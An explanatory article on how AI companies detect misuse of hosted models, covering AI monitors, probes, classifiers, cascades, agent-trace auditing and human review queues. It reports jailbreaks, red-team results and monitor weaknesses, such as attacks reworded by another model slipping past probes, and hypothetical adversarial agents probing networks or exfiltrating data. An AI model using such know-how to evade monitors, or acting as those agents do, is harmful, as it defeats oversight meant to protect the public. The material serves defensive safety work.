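# Combining AI flagging with human review of AI use: ranking suspicious interactions, random audits and their costs

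## Why AI monitors and human reviewers are combined

Companies that sell access to powerful AI models need to find the few customers who use them to do harm. They usually combine an AI monitor, an automated system that scores interactions for signs of misuse, with human reviewers, who read a small part of the traffic and judge what the users were doing. In targeted review, people read the interactions that the monitor ranked as suspicious, while a random audit covers interactions or accounts chosen at random, whatever their score. Both matter most for high-risk use, meaning use of a model in a field where misuse could cause severe harm, such as biology or offensive cyber work.

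### What the logs make possible

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer or a cloud company controls, and users reach it through an account. They send it messages, called prompts, either by typing in a chat window or by writing software that uses an API, an interface for programs. The prompts and the model's responses pass through the company's systems, and the company can store them. By default, OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs" of API use for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, responses and the outputs of its classifiers.

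Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but some users get past the refusal with a jailbreak, an input designed to make the model do what its training should prevent. The company cannot take back a response it has sent, but it can review the log later with a different model or a human reader, on whom the same trick may well not work. Late discovery helps a great deal if the user needs many more answers before doing any damage, but very little if one answer was enough.

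Some misuse can be detected only when classifiers analyze many requests together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as examples. For this reason, in June 2026 the company began keeping traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers who had previously used its models under zero-retention terms.

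### Why neither check is enough alone

Human reviewers cannot read every message people send to AI systems. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) counted 2,627 million messages a day on OpenAI's consumer plans in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each message could read 960 in an eight-hour day, so reading them all would take about 2.7 million full-time reviewers. The traffic has probably grown since, because ChatGPT had 700 million users in July 2025 and OpenAI claimed more than 1 billion a year later, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

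Software can handle such volumes. Chatterji and colleagues used language models to sort about a million messages by topic, and no person saw the text. An AI monitor sorts interactions in a similar way, but looks for misuse. It will get some cases wrong, and the invented counts below show how these mistakes add up. They describe 100,000 interactions, of which the monitor flags 1,079. A flag means that an interaction or account scored high enough for further attention.

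| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

Four measures come out of this table:

- The base rate is the share of all interactions that are misuse: 100 of 100,000, or 0.1%.
- Recall is the share of misuse that the monitor catches: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless interactions that the monitor wrongly flags: 999 of 99,900, or 1%.
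- Precision is the share of flagged interactions that are misuse: 80 of 1,079, or about 7%.

When harmless interactions outnumber misuse by about a thousand to one, a monitor with a 1% false positive rate produces more than nine false flags in every ten. If misuse were ten times rarer, the same monitor's precision would drop below 1%, and the base rate for something like bioterrorism is presumably far lower still. A company that banned accounts based on flags alone would mostly ban innocent people. But the monitor also narrows 100,000 interactions to about 1,100, which may fit within a review budget, the number of interactions that people can read in a given period.

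Human reviewers add judgement. A vaccine researcher and someone planning to harm people may ask about the same virus in nearly the same words, and it can take a person who knows the field and can see the rest of the conversation to tell them apart. Anthropic has automated much of its own checking, but it still argues in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that human review of flags helps confirm real misuse and clear false positives.

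Even when a monitor correctly flags an account, deciding how to respond can be hard. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. About a dozen employees debated the case, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Standard. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police because it saw no credible and imminent plan, which was its threshold for a referral. Canadian police allege that the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge eight months later (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that the company would refer the same account today under its revised criteria. Human review can also fail, and the error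 here, if it was one, was in the threshold that people had set for calling the police.

### The Greenblatt and Shlegeris proposal

In *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* (January 2024), Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, combined these approaches. They asked how a company could prevent catastrophic misuse of a hosted model if jailbreaks kept working.

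Greenblatt and Shlegeris's main case is bioterrorism by a small group of people who are not top experts and would get stuck without help. Such a group would need the equivalent of many hours of expert advice. They estimate that this would take at least hundreds of prompts, and possibly thousands, and the design depends heavily on that number.

The first measure is a separate biology service. The company removes biology data, particularly on synthetic biology and virology, from its main model's training data and verifies that the resulting model is weak in biology. If some customers need answers about biology, the company trains another version on the excluded data and offers it through a separate endpoint. The remaining measures apply only to that endpoint.

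To use the biology service, a customer has to pass an identity check, for instance by submitting a passport. Companies also call this "know your customer", a term from banking. The check makes it hard to hold more than one account and lets prosecutors find the person. The Tumbler Ridge case shows why it matters to make second accounts harder to open. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who came back, but according to O'Leary it learned of a second account only after the perpetrator's name became public. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, adds an ongoing check, in which the company compares a customer's queries with the purpose they gave when they applied.

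The service also costs perhaps five times as much as the main model, so customers avoid it when they can, and the extra revenue pays for the reviewing.

Several monitors come next. They might use different underlying models, or see only the prompt or only the response, and they look for attempted jailbreaks as well as bioterrorism. Some might also see a user's earlier prompts and stated reason for access. The model itself is also trained to refuse, though Greenblatt and Shlegeris do not consider that very important. A misuser has to get past the model and all the monitors repeatedly, without being able to practise, because a failed attempt can lead to a ban.

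Experts in biology then read the interactions the monitors rate as most suspicious, perhaps 1% of the total. The company might also select some interactions uniformly at random, or always read at least a few from every user. When reviewers find evidence of bioterrorism, the company permanently bans the user, refers them to the FBI and considers suing them. It may also temporarily ban close associates. An attempted jailbreak is enough for a permanent ban. A plotter has to send hundreds of prompts, and reviewers need to confirm only one to expose the account, so this approach can work even if the monitors miss most of them.

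The proposal's test is that a red team, recruited by the company to attack its defences, should be unable to get through about 50 varied bioterrorism prompts without a very high probability of being caught. As a tripwire, the company would either close the service or spend much more on its reliability if more than three FBI investigations into suspected weapon-building were open.

The strength of this argument depends mostly on how many prompts it takes to cause harm. Greenblatt and Shlegeris doubt that between one and thirty very good answers would be enough to be dangerous, but they acknowledge that it's possible and that the disagreement could depend on this point. The assumption that harm requires many prompts also looks likely to weaken as models improve, because a more capable model gives more help per answer. Permanent bans are also a harsh rule for a service whose honest customers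 work with viruses all day, and a company that is alone in applying it may lose them to a laxer competitor.

An AI company can tolerate more missed misuse in cybercrime than in biology. Thousands or tens of thousands of people already hack for a living, so unless models become massively superhuman, they add to the harm mainly by making that labour cheaper. By one rough estimate, keeping criminals below 100,000 prompts might be enough to hold damages under $100 million. However, the company has weaker tools against cybercrime. It probably cannot keep hacking ability out of its main model, so it has to run the checks on its main service, where passport checks may be impractical and monitoring has to be cheap. Weak monitors would check everything, more expensive ones would check a random sample plus whatever looked somewhat suspicious, and people would read perhaps the most suspicious 0.01%.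 At ChatGPT's June 2025 volume and 30 seconds a message, that would take about 270 full-time readers. Reading 1%, the share allowed for the biology service, would take about 27,000.

Companies have since found a way to separate access for cyber work as well. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, but only vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences can use Claude Mythos 5.1. Their predecessors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, share one underlying model, and Anthropic gave Fable additional safeguards in cyber and biology. The widely available model thus keeps the dangerous knowledge behind those safeguards, whereas the 2024 proposal would have removed dangerous biological knowledge from such a model.

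Greenblatt and Shlegeris point out that none of these measures helps with openly released models. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own machine, so the developer can't read logs or ban accounts.

### What human reading is for

Human reading does three jobs in a design like this, and each calls for a different choice of what to read.

To catch misuse, reviewers should spend their time at the top of the monitor's ranking, where misuse is most likely. In the invented example, they would find one case in every 13 or 14 flagged interactions and roughly one in every 5,000 unflagged ones.

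To measure the monitor's recall, reviewers also have to read a random sample of the interactions it did not flag. Once they have read all 1,079 flags, they know that 80 are real cases and 999 are false alarms, so the company can calculate the precision. But they don't know about the 20 cases the monitor missed, and the flags would look the same if it had missed 2,000. The sample has to be random because any other selection rule would systematically miss some kinds of cases.

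Human review can deter people from attempting misuse. Users who think a person may read any given prompt have a reason to behave, provided that the risk of being caught and the penalty outweigh what they would gain from misuse. For this to work, users have to know that people review prompts. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses a related idea. It treats safeguards as barriers that take misusers time to get past, has a red team measure how much time, and then estimates how many would-be attackers would be unwilling to spend that long.

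Greenblatt and Shlegeris discuss random audits in one sentence and do not specify which purpose the audits would serve. The two versions they mention would work quite differently. Sampling uniformly from all interactions would mostly select those of the heaviest users, while sampling a few interactions from each user would have a person look at every account, including one that sends very little.

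All of this requires that someone at the AI company be allowed to read the logs, which business customers have resisted. According to Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026), financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt Anthropic's strongest models under the 30-day retention rule. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a system that lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage and sends flags to their own staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) had previewed a similar arrangement in August, under which OpenAI's employees learn the category and severity of an alert but never see the text. A bank's security team may well be better placed than Anthropic to notice a thief using stolen credentials, but review by the customer is a poor check if the customer itself is misusing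 the model. The AI company also learns much less about its monitor's mistakes unless customers report back.

### From log to sanction

Where the company does its own reviewing, the steps run roughly as follows:

1. The company logs each prompt and response with the account and, after an identity check, the person behind it.
2. AI monitors score the interactions, both singly and across an account's recent history.
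3. The company ranks the scores and flags as many cases as the review budget allows. It may add a random selection.
4. Reviewers read these cases and decide which are misuse. Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggest pausing users who have many prompts waiting for review, so that the delay does no further harm.
5. The company tells the user what it has found. Microsoft does this by email and, unless the abuse is severe or recurring, typically gives the customer an opportunity to explain or fix the problem.
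6. The company imposes a sanction, the term for whatever a detected misuser loses. It can suspend or close the account. A report to an employer or the police can cost the person a job or their liberty.

Designs differ in how early a person reviews the evidence. In the 2024 proposal, experts read it before anyone permanently loses an account. In Clymer and colleagues' example, repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and they specify human review only at the end, for incidents serious enough to report to the authorities. Waiting for repeated flags protects users whom the monitor misjudges by chance, since chance errors seldom happen several times in a row. It does much less to protect a researcher who studies a dangerous pathogen, because their legitimate work will set off the monitor every working day.

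## How AI monitors score interactions and accounts

An AI monitor's score is usually a number between 0 and 1 that should rise with the likelihood of misuse, and the company flags anything that scores above a threshold it chooses. Some monitors cost about a million times as much to run as others, so the company also has to decide which monitor to run on which traffic.

### Word counts and probes

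The monitors that need the least computation count words. They learn from labelled examples which words tend to appear in dangerous requests, then add up the evidence in each new message. They ignore word order and context, so a programmer's question about how to kill a process on a server may score like a threat. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained a word-count classifier as a baseline, and it did far worse than their activation probe.

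A probe reuses work that the monitored model has already done. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, its activations. These hold a good deal of information about what the text means. The simplest kind of probe turns them into a score with one formula:

score = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Developers run labelled harmful and harmless text through the model and adjust w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible.

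A probe adds only a small calculation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for Gemma 3 27B, an openly released Google model. A probe on all its layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate, much smaller model over the same text needs about 8 billion per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

The formula gives one score per token, but developers need one score for the whole text. Averaging over all the tokens can miss a short harmful passage in a long document, and taking the highest token score can get a harmless conversation flagged because of one odd token. Most recent probes therefore smooth the scores over a short stretch of text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) selected a probe for detecting cyber misuse that takes weighted averages over windows of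 ten tokens and keeps the highest. On very long prompts, it missed 3% of attacks, while a probe that averaged over all the tokens missed 99%.

McKenzie and colleagues tested how well probes detect "high-stakes" interactions, in which the model's answer could have serious consequences, in unfamiliar material. This category is broader than misuse because it includes requests for medical or investment advice. The researchers trained the probes on about 8,000 synthetic examples and tested them on six datasets from other sources, each with equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes cases.

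In pairs of one high-stakes case and one other case, the probe scored the high-stakes case higher about 92% of the time. However, with the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. A probe can rank cases well overall and still do poorly at a strict threshold, because many high-stakes cases score no higher than the highest-scoring other cases.

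Probes also react to individual words. One person asked whether it was very wrong to have used an emergency exit to collect a food delivery. The probe rated the question high-stakes until the researchers deleted the word "emergency". Wording can also lower the score of a serious request. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe will be used noticeably improved the probe, which suggests that some of the weakness comes from synthetic training data.

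### Classifiers that read the text

The more expensive kind of text classifier is a second language model that developers have trained only to score text. It works from the text of the prompt or response, so it can run on traffic from a model whose activations are unavailable.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds classifiers from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is permitted and what is restricted. For instance, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, but purifying restricted chemicals is not. A language model writes example prompts and responses for each category. The developers expand this set by translating and paraphrasing the examples and applying known jailbreak techniques, then train the classifiers on the result. To cover a new kind of harm, the company can change the list and generate new data.

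One classifier scores the prompt. Another scores the response as the model writes it, estimating after each token how likely the complete response is to be harmful. The system cuts the response off as soon as that estimate crosses a threshold.

The first prototype of Anthropic's classifiers resisted paid red teamers well but refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues tested an improved version on jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from its training data. With the classifiers, the model blocked 95% of these attempts, compared with 14% without them. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, with a larger increase for questions about chemistry. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

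The 95% is recall on attempts that the researchers generated, all of them about ten questions on chemical weapons. Recall on real traffic is unknown, because nobody knows how many real misusers were in Anthropic's traffic. Every recall figure for monitors of this kind has the same limit, because researchers measure recall on staged misuse and false positives on something closer to ordinary use.

Scoring the prompt and the response separately also loses information. The response "Yes, but double the amount" is harmless if the prompt was about pancakes but could be dangerous if it was about something else. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the response together with the prompt that led to it. It used about 50% more compute. Red teamers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older system in 695,000 queries and two in the new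 one in 226,000. The rate fell by about half, although the new rate is based on only two cases.

### Language models that judge and explain

A company can also give a general-purpose language model an exchange and instructions on what to look for, and have it return a verdict. The company can change the policy by rewriting the instructions, without retraining the model. The model can also explain its verdict, which saves time for the human reviewer who checks the flag. However, according to Kramár and colleagues, using a model as capable as the one being monitored to check every interaction could double costs.

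They compared both approaches on cyber misuse, looking only at users' messages, not the responses. The table gives error rates for the probe they selected and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-sized Google model, instructed to detect attacks.

| Type of input | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless cybersecurity questions | Wrongly flagged | 7% | 14% |
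| Harmless cybersecurity conversations | Wrongly flagged | 11% | 20% |
| Short attacks | Missed | 9% | 9% |
| Attacks within very long prompts | Missed | 3% | 6% |
| Attacks that develop over a conversation | Missed | 26% | 14% |
| Attacks reworded by another AI model | Missed | 42% | 21% |

Overall the two are about equally accurate, but their costs differ by a factor of more than 10,000. The language model does better when the meaning is disguised or depends on following the conversation, but it raises more false alarms about people who merely discuss security.

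False positive rates vary widely by type of prompt, which a single overall rate hides. The probe wrongly flags harmless security questions about ten times as often as ordinary prompts, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash the ratio is nearly 50. Security professionals are therefore much more likely than other customers to be wrongly flagged. This is partly the developers' choice, because when they set the probe's threshold, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack and 25 times as bad as a false alarm on a security question.

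Asking a monitor to reason in writing before it answers does not necessarily make its verdict more accurate. McKenzie and colleagues tried this with six models, and it substantially improved only one of them. The smallest model often failed to give a valid answer. Reasoning also takes time, which is a much bigger problem if the monitor has to stop a response midway than if it reads logs afterwards.

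### Cascades

A cascade is a chain of monitors in which a cheap one screens everything and costlier ones see only what it passes on. The final system that Cunningham and colleagues built works like this:

1. A probe scores every exchange while the model is responding.
2. If the score stays below a first threshold, nothing more happens. This covers about 94.5% of traffic.
3. If it goes above, the system sends the exchange to a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models.
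4. The system combines the two raw scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier.
5. If the combined score crosses a second threshold, the system refuses. This happens to about 0.05% of traffic.

Out of 100,000 exchanges, the probe passes about 5,500 on and the system would refuse about 50. These figures come from a month of real Claude traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, when the system scored exchanges without acting on its scores.

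In an earlier version of the cascade, both stages were text classifiers. The first used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If a full second-stage check counts as 1 unit of compute, the first stage used 0.33 units per exchange and the second averaged 0.1, so the first stage accounted for about 77% of the total. Replacing it with a probe removed nearly all of that share, and the whole system's compute fell from 28% of the previous generation's to 3.5%. If that previous generation used about as much compute as the classifiers that Sharma and colleagues measured, the new monitoring adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

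Accuracy did not seem to suffer. Red teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, the lowest rate of the systems compared. The counts are too small to show that it is better than the exchange classifier, but there is no sign that it is worse. A likely reason for this is that the probe and the text classifier tend to make different mistakes. Together they let through fewer recorded jailbreak attempts than a pair of text classifiers did.

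These results do not include a recall figure for real misuse, and recall cannbe calculated from the 0.05% refusal rate alone. If real attempts to get help with weapons are much rarer than one exchange in 2,000, which seems likely, most of the refusals were false alarms. Large services would also still have a lot to read, since 0.05% of ChatGPT's June 2025 volume would be about 1.3 million messages a day.

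A cascade cannot catch misuse that its first stage misses. If the first stage passes on 95% of misuse and the second catches 90% of what it receives, the cascade catches 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%. Developers therefore set the first threshold low and accept many false positives, because a false positive at this stage only uses some extra computation. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a probe could work as a first filter with a false positive rate of 20% to 40%, which would be intolerable if each flag led to a refusal. OpenAI's systems, as Cunningham and colleagues describe them, use an even simpler first stage that checks only whether the content is about biology. If it is, a monitor that uses more computation assesses whether it is dangerous.

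Developers also differ on which cases to pass on. Anthropic's cascade passes on everything that looks suspicious. Kramár and colleagues trust the probe when its score is very high or very low, and send only the uncertain cases in between to a language model. Their cascade sent about 8% of cases to the language model and made fewer errors than either monitor alone. They estimate that a cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash can outperform Flash alone at around a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. McKenzie and colleagues also passed on the middle scores in their experiment, but they say they would not recommend this in practice, where a high score is meant to send the case on for a closer look.

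### Auditing what agents do

An AI agent carries out a task through actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. The log of these actions, called a trace, can contain dozens of steps, most of them routine. A language model could check every step, but each check adds to the cost.

Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, tested a gate of simple rules in front of the language model. A rule might match a single action or a sequence, such as an agent opening sensitive data and later sending something outside. When a rule matches, the gate holds the action back while Claude Sonnet 5.5 reads the recent part of the trace and classifies the action as benign, suspicious or malicious. One "malicious" verdict or three "suspicious" ones flag the whole trace.

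Claude Sonnet 5.5 also tuned the gate. Over five rounds it looked at unsafe traces that the system had missed and safe ones that it had flagged, and proposed new rules and new instructions for the auditor. The researchers accepted a proposal only if it raised this quantity:

recall − false positive rate − 0.1 × (cost ÷ original cost)

They then tested the result on 149 recorded runs of agents doing simulated office work, of which 81 were unsafe.

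| | Unsafe traces caught | Safe traces flagged | Audits per trace | Tokens per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Gate before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Gate after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate caught most of what full auditing caught, with less than a third of the tokens and half the false alarms. The untuned gate did badly even though it sent most actions to the auditor, so the auditor's generic instructions probably hurt it more than the skipped steps did.

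Full auditing caught ten unsafe traces that the tuned gate missed. In five, the gate skipped the decisive action. In the other five, the auditor looked at the right action but judged it too leniently, or did not collect enough "suspicious" verdicts to flag the trace. Better gate rules would therefore prevent only about half of these misses.

The test was small, with the tuned gate wrongly flagging four of 68 safe traces and full auditing wrongly flagging eight. On another set of runs that the researchers had held back from tuning, the tuned gate flagged 24.2% of safe traces. More than half the traces in the main test were unsafe, a far higher share than in normal use. If one trace in a thousand were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, about one flag in 82 would be correct with the tuned gate and one in 146 with full auditing.

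Zhang and colleagues' recall figures also count a trace as detected when Anthropic's own safety filter refused to let Claude read it because of its harmful content. That is sensible in practice, since these traces were nearly always unsafe. Without these refusals, recall was at least 64.2% for full auditing and at least 55.6% for the tuned gate.

### From messages to accounts

Some misuse can't be detected from a single interaction. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, gives an example from Anthropic's work on models that operate a computer. A user who asks an AI model to click a button on a website could be a developer testing a page, or could be running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with millions of fake clicks. Only the number and pattern of requests distinguish the two, so a monitor that scores requests one at a time has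 to give both the same score.

The simplest way to score an account is to count its flags. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000 and catches one harmful message in ten. A misuser who sends 50 harmful messages then has a 99.5% chance of at least one flag, but an honest customer who sends 1,000 messages has a 63% chance. If the company waits for three flags, the honest customer's risk drops to 8%, while the misuser's chance of being caught is still 89%.

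The real numbers would be less favourable because this calculation assumes that errors are independent. In practice, a monitor that misses a harmful message once will probably miss it again, and false alarms recur in the same way. Judging accounts by a fixed number of flags also penalises heavy users. A business that sends 100,000 harmless messages would collect about 100 false flags. Dividing the flags by the number of messages corrects for this, but then a heavy user who does one terrible thing hardly stands out. A company would probably want to look at both the flag rate and the single worst score.

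A more basic limit is that counting only adds up suspicion the monitor has already found. Every click in the click farm may score zero. Detecting the farm requires looking at the interactions together, and there are usually too many for a language model to read at once.

Anthropic's method, which Sumers and colleagues published in February 2025, summarises interactions in two stages. A language model first condenses each prompt and response, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred tokens that record what the user wanted and what happened in the real world. The model can then read hundreds of these summaries in a single input, usually all from one user, and write a report on how that person uses the service, with references to typical interactions. It also assigns the account a level of harm, which the company uses to choose reports for human review.

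The method can detect misuse that nobody thought to list. Anthropic told the model to report anything plainly harmful, even if its instructions did not mention it, and the model flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the instructions did not cover. A classifier with a fixed list of harms might well have missed them.

A summary can also leave out or invent important details. Anthropic staff compared a sample of first-stage summaries with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether harm had occurred. The reports on whole accounts are harder to check because they contain more interpretation. Reviewers who agreed that a report looked worrying then read the interactions it cited and a random sample of the user's other prompts, so they did not rely entirely on the model's choice of evidence. Sumers and colleagues call the reports highly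 reliable but give no recall or precision for them. The worst behaviour they had found outside known testing was limited advertising spam, so real use had not yet provided much of a test against serious misuse.

Anthropic used a related system, Clio, to find broad patterns of use. Clio also summarises interactions, but it groups similar ones from many users, which could show the company that a new type of fraud is spreading. The two-stage summaries are for identifying which account is responsible. In early 2025 Anthropic was also extending these summaries to cyber and weapons-related risks, to help experts see how people were using its models in those fields.

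### When a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance

A monitor's score is often not a probability, even if it falls between 0 and 1. A monitor is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the interactions it scores at 0.8 are misuse. Reviewers can check this by labeling a sample of interactions from each range of scores and comparing the share that are misuse with the scores.

Calibration is separate from the ability to rank. Halving all of a calibrated monitor's scores would mean they no longer matched the true frequencies, but the order would stay the same, so reviewers would read the same cases first. A company can ignore calibration if it only wants a ranking from one monitor, but it needs calibrated scores to combine monitors, compare accounts that different monitors scored, or predict how many flags will be correct.

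Scores mislead mainly because of the base rate. Developers often train monitors on data with far more misuse than real traffic contains. Suppose half of the training examples are misuse and the monitor is perfectly calibrated on them. A score of 0.8 then means odds of 4 to 1 in favour of misuse. If only one real interaction in 1,000 is misuse, multiplying those odds by 1/999 gives 4 to 999, or about a 0.4% chance of misuse. The score would have to be about 0.99975 to mean an 80% chance in real traffic.

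This correction assumes that misuse looks the same in training as in real life, and that harmless use does too. Usually neither is quite true. McKenzie and colleagues found that even on test sets that were half high-stakes, their probes' scores were mostly lower than the true share of high-stakes cases. Most of the language-model monitors they tested were also poorly calibrated. Because the probe was miscalibrated, they could not assume it was least certain at 0.5, so their cascade treated its median score as the most uncertain point.

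A company can recalibrate a monitor by having reviewers label real interactions, then replacing the scores in each range with the share of interactions there that were misuse. This is fairly quick for high scores but takes a lot of reading for low scores, because so few of those interactions are misuse. A recalibrated score may still be right on average but wrong for a particular group. Because harmless security questions set off the Gemini monitors so often, the same score probably indicates a lower chance of misuse for a security firm's account than for an ordinary one.

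Verdicts in words need the same treatment. Zhang and colleagues tested a rule that flags a trace if it receives three "suspicious" verdicts. In the main test, the rule added eight correct detections and one false alarm for the tuned gate. On the other held-back set, it added two correct detections and five false alarms. Only the traces differed between the two tests, which used the same auditor and instructions.

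## Turning scores into a queue for human review

Suppose an AI company handles 10 million interactions a day, ten of which are misuse. A monitor with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would flag nine of those ten, along with about 10,000 harmless interactions. Reviewers who took the flags in random order would read about 1,100 for every real case.

The company can run a more expensive monitor on the flags, as in the cascades described above. If this second monitor keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, about eight of the remaining 108 flags are real cases.

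| | Misuse | Harmless | Share that is misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All interactions | 10 | 9,999,990 | 0.0001% |
| After the first monitor | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| After the second monitor | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% |

A small team can read 108 interactions a day. If the team picked them at random from all 10 million, it would find a case of misuse about once every 25 years. With the monitors, two of the ten daily cases still go unreviewed unless a random audit happens to include them.

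The 1% is probably optimistic. The harmless interactions that set off the first monitor look the most like misuse, so the second monitor will misclassify them more often than ordinary traffic. If it wrongly flagged 5% of them, reviewers would have to read about 500 false flags to find the same eight cases.

### Why false alarms matter more than recall

Computer security researchers met this problem earlier in intrusion detection, the searching of activity logs for signs of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined an office with a couple of dozen users whose machines wrote a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records, so the base rate was about 20 records in a million.

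His argument uses Bayes' theorem. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Recall cannot exceed 1, so b × r is at most b. When b is tiny, 1 − b is almost 1, so the second term in the denominator is almost exactly f. The false positive rate therefore has to be about as small as the base rate for even half the flags to be correct.

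In Axelsson's office, a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at the same false positive rate, 58% of its alarms would still be real. But at 100 false alarms a day, at most about 2% of its alarms could be real, even if it caught every intrusion.

Misuse in the AI example is 20 times rarer still. For two thirds of the flags to be correct at 90% recall, the monitors could raise only four or five false flags a day. That is a false positive rate of about 1 in 2 million, but the two monitors' combined rate is 1 in 100,000.

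Axelsson was mainly worried about the person who has to respond to the alarms. He found no experiments in computer security on how people respond to false alarms, so he relied on studies of operators in settings such as power stations, paper mills and ships. He concluded that most people would lose faith in a system once half its alarms were false. By that standard, a precision of 7.5% is far too low. His figure probably doesn't carry over directly to reviewers at an AI company, because they are paid to read flags and can expect most of them to be harmless, while his security officer probably had other duties. Even so, a reviewer who sees 12 harmless cases for each real one may well start to skim.

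Grouping flags by account reduces the number of reviews. If all eight true flags come from one account and the 100 false ones come from 30 security firms, reviewers can do 31 reviews instead of 108. They also see each interaction in context. But the company then needs one score per account, which raises the problems with heavy users described earlier.

### Which case to read first

The simplest rule is to review the cases most likely to be misuse first. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) reports that LinkedIn has ranked posts for review this way. Another rule ranks cases by the probability of misuse multiplied by its severity, the harm expected if the case is real. A company can refine this by counting only the harm that a prompt review could still prevent.

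These rules can give completely different orders. In the invented cases below, harm is in arbitrary units.

| Case | Probability of misuse | Harm if real | Share that prompt review would prevent | Probability × harm | Preventable harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An account that is writing scam emails | 60% | 10 | 50% | 6 | 3 |
| An AI agent that is probing a company's network | 20% | 50 | 80% | 10 | 8 |
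| A finished exchange about a pathogen, from an account that has since closed | 2% | 1,000 | 5% | 20 | 1 |

- Ranked by probability, the order is scam, network, pathogen.
- Ranked by probability times harm, it is pathogen, network, scam.
- Ranked by preventable harm, it is network, scam, pathogen.

Preventable harm seems like the right target if the review is meant to stop misuse, but nobody can estimate it well. If the pathogen case would do 10,000 units of harm instead of 1,000, it moves from last place to first, and estimates of the damage from a biological attack can easily differ by a factor of ten. The probability is just as uncertain, because monitors are hardest to calibrate at low scores. Ranking by probability alone requires none of these guesses, but reviewers would spend their day on scams.

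Review time matters too. If the network case takes an hour of reading logs and the scam case takes ten minutes, an hour of review prevents 18 units of harm when spent on cases like the scam and 8 when spent on the network case. A company with more cases than it can read should therefore rank them by preventable harm per minute of review.

A company can avoid weighing a scam against a pandemic by giving each kind of harm its own queue and reviewers. Different harms need different expertise anyway, since a virologist would not be much help in judging malware. The company still has to divide reviewers between the queues, but it makes that decision openly and rarely, instead of relying on a severity score for every case.

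### How Meta ranks posts

Social media companies have the most experience of ranking at this scale. Facebook had about 60 billion posts a month in spring 2023 and about 15,000 reviewers, according to figures cited in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024). Those posts come to about 2 billion a day, not far below ChatGPT's daily message count two years later.

Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes ranking posts for review by the severity of the harm, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules. The ranking replaced reviewing reported posts in chronological order. Meta later explained that reviewers used to spend most of their time on posts users had reported, and often too much of it on minor or clearly harmless ones.

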